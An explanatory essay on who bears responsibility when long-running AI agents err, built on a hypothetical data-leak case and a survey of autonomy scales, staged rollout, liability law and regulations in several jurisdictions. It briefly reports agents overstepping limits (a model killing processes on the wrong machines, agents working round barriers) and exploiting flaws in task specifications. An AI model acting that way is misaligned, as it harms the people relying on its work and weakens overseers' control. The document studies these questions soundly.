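Even a well-designed harness will let some mistakes through, and other people may build on them before anyone notices. Somebody then has to correct the record and perhaps pay for the damage. The model's developer, the company that built the harness, the organisation that deployed the agent and the person who gave it the task may all have made choices that led to the mistake, but the agent may have taken the harmful step days after the last of those choices.

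### One faulty result, four parties

Suppose the team with the four training recipes works in a university laboratory and runs one company's model in another company's harness. On Monday a researcher gives the agent its question and tells it to keep the test examples out of the training data. On Wednesday night the harness compacts the run into a summary that omits that instruction. The agent then builds the training data for recipe C from a folder that also holds the test examples. Recipe C gets the lowest error, the researcher approves the report on Friday, and the laboratory publishes it.

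Over the next two months, a start-up spends $200,000 training a model with recipe C, and a second laboratory bases a paper on the result. The start-up's new model is no better than its old one. An engineer there reads the published code and finds the leak.

| Party | Contribution to the mistake | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained a model that mixed the data without checking | The instruction had gone, and the contract makes the deployer responsible for how it uses the model |
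| Harness builder | Wrote a compaction step that did not protect instructions | The manual warned that summaries lose detail |
| Laboratory | Published without testing recipe C on fresh examples | It followed the usual practice in its field |
| Researcher | Approved the report | The instruction was correct, and nothing in the report looked wrong |

Each defence has some merit. A common approach in the economics of law is to hold liable whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Here that is probably the harness builder, since pinning an instruction takes only a few dozen tokens. But the laboratory could have caught the leak, whatever its cause, by testing recipe C on new examples. The start-up could have run the same test for a small fraction of $200,000.

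Nobody made a decision on Wednesday night, when the mistake happened. The researcher's last decision before the leak was on Monday, and the next was on Friday, when the report already looked finished. Responsibility therefore has to rest on choices made before and after the run, such as how the harness stores instructions and what the laboratory tests before it publishes.

Establishing who made which choice takes evidence. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) separates three problems that agents create for science: whether people can see what happened, who is responsible, and whether anyone can verify the result. In the recipe case, the start-up would need to get the agent's transcript from the laboratory and the faulty summary from whoever stored it. To repeat the run, it would also need the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn.

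Correcting the result should not wait until the parties have settled who pays. The laboratory published the report under its own name, so it is the obvious party to withdraw the claim and warn others. A provenance record would show which of the laboratory's findings relied on the leaked data, but not who outside the laboratory had used recipe C. The second laboratory would then have to correct its own paper and warn its readers.

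### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

One response is to rule out the most autonomous agents. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that the more control people give up, the greater the risks to them. An inaccurate model that only picks a tool may pick the wrong one, but if it also decides each next step, its errors can cascade. The researchers accept that agents have benefits, such as helping a blind person use a busy staircase, but think semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

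They set out five levels of autonomy.

| Name | What the model controls | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the flow of the program | Everything |
| Router | Which path the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including its inputs | What the functions do |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
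| Fully autonomous agent | The writing and running of new code | Nothing |

The strongest objection is that a ban on the top level would cover either too much or too little. The agent in the recipe comparison writes and runs scripts all week, so it would count as fully autonomous under the table's definition. A ban based on that definition would cover the coding agents that companies already use every day. Elsewhere in the paper, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". Under that definition, an agent inside a sandbox would be acceptable, and safety would depend on whether the sandbox could contain it.

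Whether an agent writes new code is also a poor sign of how dangerous it is, since GPT-5.6 Sol killed processes on the wrong virtual machines using only ordinary commands. Mitchell and colleagues' more general claim, that risk rises as people give up control, is easier to defend. It fits the finding by Qu and colleagues that agents overreached least in the coding product that asks before it continues. But Mitchell and colleagues based their argument on earlier research and product descriptions, and did not measure how much risk each level of autonomy adds.

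### Granting autonomy in levels

Organisations can also use a scale of this kind to decide what to permit. One might allow multi-step agents in a sandbox but let only tool-calling systems access customer records. This matches an agent's freedom to the damage it could do. The scale also gives buyers, insurers and regulators a common vocabulary.

An agent may not stay at the level of autonomy somebody approved. The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey of 30 prominent agents, uses its own five-level scale, on which a higher number means less user involvement. Chat agents are at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Enterprise agents are at levels 1 and 2 while a company designs them, but at levels 3 to 5 once they are in use. A permit based on how people work with an enterprise agent during design would therefore understate its autonomy in use.

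A single level also leaves out what the agent can access. A level 5 agent that can only read public data may be safer than a level 2 agent that can make payments. A permit would be more useful if it specified the agent's access, how long it may run and which of its actions are irreversible.

### Widening deployment step by step

Another approach is to release an agent to a few users, monitor it, and expand access if nothing serious happens. OpenAI did roughly this when it restored access to its long-running model. The main argument for this approach is that some behaviour appears only in real use, and a small release limits the damage while people learn about that behaviour.

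This approach can miss a serious fault in the agent when the release is small. If a failure occurs in a share r of tasks, and tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tasks is (1 − r)^n. The table sets r to GPT-6 Astra's rate of severe flags in OpenAI's simulations, about 6 in 10,000 tasks.

| Tasks in the first stage | Chance of seeing no severe case |
|---|---|
| 100 | 94% |
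| 500 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 55% |
| 5,000 | 5% |

A company that moved on after 500 tasks without a failure would have learned little about failures this rare. These figures also assume that the monitor recognises every case at once, but the leak in recipe C took two months to surface. If the harness builder had doubled its users every two weeks without a reported problem, it would have had 16 times as many by then.

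A company can partly answer this objection by making each stage longer and auditing a sample of old results before starting the next. That would slow the release, and competitors may not wait. Staging also does not settle who compensates those affected in the early stages, some of whom, like the start-up, never agreed to take part.

### Relying on existing law

Some argue that existing rules are largely sufficient because people and companies make and use every agent. Manufacturers already answer for defective products, professionals for careless work and employers for what their staff do in the course of their jobs. Courts have applied such rules to new technologies before, and a special law for agents could soon be out of date.

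Some legislatures have adapted the old rules. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case, and defendants can still blame one another.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and can make a manufacturer liable for a defect that a later update introduces. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates people only for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data they do not use for work, so it would not cover the start-up's wasted $200,000.

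The best argument against relying on existing law is that it poorly covers wasted work, corrupted data and false conclusions, which make up much of the harm that agents do without an attacker. The start-up has no contract with any of the four parties. It could sue for negligence, but courts in many countries restrict compensation for purely financial losses. Employment law does not automatically fill the gap, because an agent is not an employee. Professional duties apply to the researcher who approved the report, but they are a weak basis for recovering money from a harness builder.

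### Rules that companies write for themselves

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft opened a six-week consultation on a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own MAI models. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) explains that the code ranks above operators' policies, which rank above users' preferences. Operators are the organisations and individuals that build products on the models, and the draft makes them responsible for using the models appropriately.

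Under the draft, a model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, and it must not hide its actions from human auditors. Autonomous work has an agreed stopping condition, and the model may not continue past it or restart without new authorisation. A model with access to a whole system should have as few privileges as possible and should show people any lasting change before making it. If the model can complete a task only by meaningfully violating the code, it must fail the task.

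This last rule addresses the overreach that begins when an agent looks for a way round a barrier, and it gives the agent an acceptable way to fail. But the model still has to recognise the violation and judge whether it is "meaningful". The agent that leaked the test data had no sign that it was breaking a rule, so this rule would not have stopped it.

The draft does not cover other companies' models that Microsoft hosts, and Microsoft is not yet using it in training. A revised version, due towards the end of the year, will guide model development from 2027. The draft does not change anyone's legal or contractual obligations. Hennis, who writes for a consultancy, advises organisations to treat it "as evidence, not as a control". They can at least test some of it, for example by checking whether a model stops at the agreed point.

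Two other Microsoft documents divide the work differently. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, the company's internal standard now has separate chapters for developers and deployers, with different requirements for models, platforms and applications. This resembles the division in the recipe case, although an internal standard does not bind an independent harness builder. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) concentrates on threats to national security and large-scale public safety, and leaves other risks to the company's broader rules. A false research result would normally fall under those broader rules.

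### What developers disclose

Outsiders can hold companies to their own rules only if they can see how the agents behave. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index had formal public documents on the safety and evaluation of the agent itself. Most of the Index's safety entries (135 of 240) were empty. Developers published far more about what their products could do than about safety.

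Companies had four weeks to correct their entries in the AI Agent Index. By publication, 23% had responded, with substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. A company may test its agent thoroughly and publish nothing, so the Index measures disclosure, not safety. It also describes agents from 2025, and some developers have published more since.

If the builder of a harness doesn't publish how often the harness loses instructions during compaction, a deployer such as a laboratory may have to test this itself, although the builder could test it once and give every customer the results. It is also harder to blame the laboratory for choosing a poor harness if no seller published the figures it needed to compare harnesses.

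### What scientists want to keep under human control

In November 2026 the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research organisation, published *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, which draws on interviews with 17 natural, applied and social scientists. According to the interviews, their trust in agents depends on validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Many of the scientists welcomed help with large datasets, code, documentation and administration, but they wanted people to verify the findings and take responsibility for them.

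The interviews also suggest that scientists should help decide which tasks agents take on, how they operate and how they are evaluated. A correct answer may still be unusable if nobody can inspect how the agent produced it, or if the agent read confidential files without permission. Several participants said they checked AI answers against the original publications. One early-career biologist deliberately limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach.

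In the case of recipe C, this view makes the researcher who approved the report answerable for it. That is reasonable for scientific credit, because somebody has to defend or withdraw the finding. It is a less fair way to decide who pays, because the researcher could not have known about the faulty summary. The scientists called for clear guidelines and for someone to enforce them.

Seventeen people from a network that Ai2 had built through an earlier survey cannot represent all of science. Some were excited about faster progress, while others worried about whether human scientists would still have a role. Ai2 proposes tests based on their concerns, such as checking whether a coding agent opens files it isn't authorised to open, but has not yet developed them.

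### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed binding rules on human oversight, which apply to "high-risk" systems. Providers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, watch for the tendency to trust automated output too much, override a result and stop the system. Organisations that deploy the systems must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

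These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for many of them, but according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an amending regulation that delays them came into force on 27 July. The rules for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay gives a European committee time to publish the technical standards.

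The listed uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The regulated products include medical devices and machinery. The rules would cover an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that compares training recipes, even if the second agent's mistake cost more.

Within its scope, the Act covers failures that involve no attacker and changes made after deployment. Providers must keep monitoring a system once it is in use, and a substantial modification they did not plan for requires a new assessment. A deployer that makes such a change can take on the provider's duties. These rules are hard to apply when an agent changes itself by saving a new skill or rewriting its harness, because the change may be one that neither the provider nor the deployer chose.

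Approval fatigue is a further weakness, because a company could appoint a trained overseer, provide a stop button and still miss the faulty step.

### Singapore, the UK and China

Singapore has addressed agents more directly, but without binding rules. In January 2026 its media and technology regulator, IMDA, published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. IMDA asks organisations to limit an agent's access and autonomy in advance, decide when a person must approve its actions, test it, introduce it gradually and keep monitoring it. The framework covers erroneous and unauthorised actions as well as attacks, so it fits the risks of long-running agents well.

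It also calls for organisations to allocate responsibilities among their staff and outside suppliers. In the recipe case, a contract could have required the harness builder to preserve instructions and keep every summary. But the framework is voluntary, and a small laboratory may have little power to negotiate such terms with a large supplier.

The UK has no general AI law, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 covers significant decisions about people that software makes without meaningful human involvement. The people affected have the right to learn about the decision, contest it and have a person intervene. These rights apply to each new decision, even if the agent has changed since its release, and whether or not an attack was involved. The Act therefore covers an agent that wrongly rejects a loan application, but probably not one that damages a research database.

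China's binding *Interim Measures* for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public. Providers must act on illegal content they discover while a service is running, including by retraining the model, so their duties continue after release. The measures also call for better accuracy and reliability, which are concerns separate from attacks, but most of the detail is about content. The measures do not cover organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, which excludes many internal research and coding agents.

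### NIST and US law

In the United States, NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support technical standards, shared protocols and research on the security and identity of agents. Any resulting standards will be voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The work mostly concerns security, but when NIST requested advice in January 2026, it also asked about models that cause harm without hostile input, for example by exploiting a flaw in their task specification. It is still unclear how far the standards will cover changes after deployment.

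Binding US rules come mainly from the states. California's AB 316 applies whether or not there was an attack, and it covers people who modify or use a system after its release. SB 53, also a California law, requires the largest developers of advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. The reporting duty continues after release. The law covers some losses of control that involve no attacker, including risks from a developer's internal use of its models. But a risk is catastrophic under SB 53 only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

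| Measure | Binding? | Covers changes after deployment? | Covers failures without an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | Yes, in listed uses and products |
| Singapore's agent framework | No | Yes, through monitoring | Yes |
| NIST's agent initiative | No | Not settled | Partly |
| UK data law | Yes | Yes, for each new decision | Yes, for significant decisions about people |
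| China's *Interim Measures* | Yes, for public services | Yes, mainly for content | Partly |
| California's AB 316 | Yes | Yes | Yes, once somebody sues |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for the largest developers | Yes, through incident reports | Yes, for catastrophic risks |

AB 316 is the only binding measure that would clearly help the start-up, and only if California law governed its claim. It would stop the laboratory and the two companies from defending themselves by blaming the agent. The start-up would still have to show which of them caused its loss, and the summary that could prove this may exist only on the harness builder's servers.
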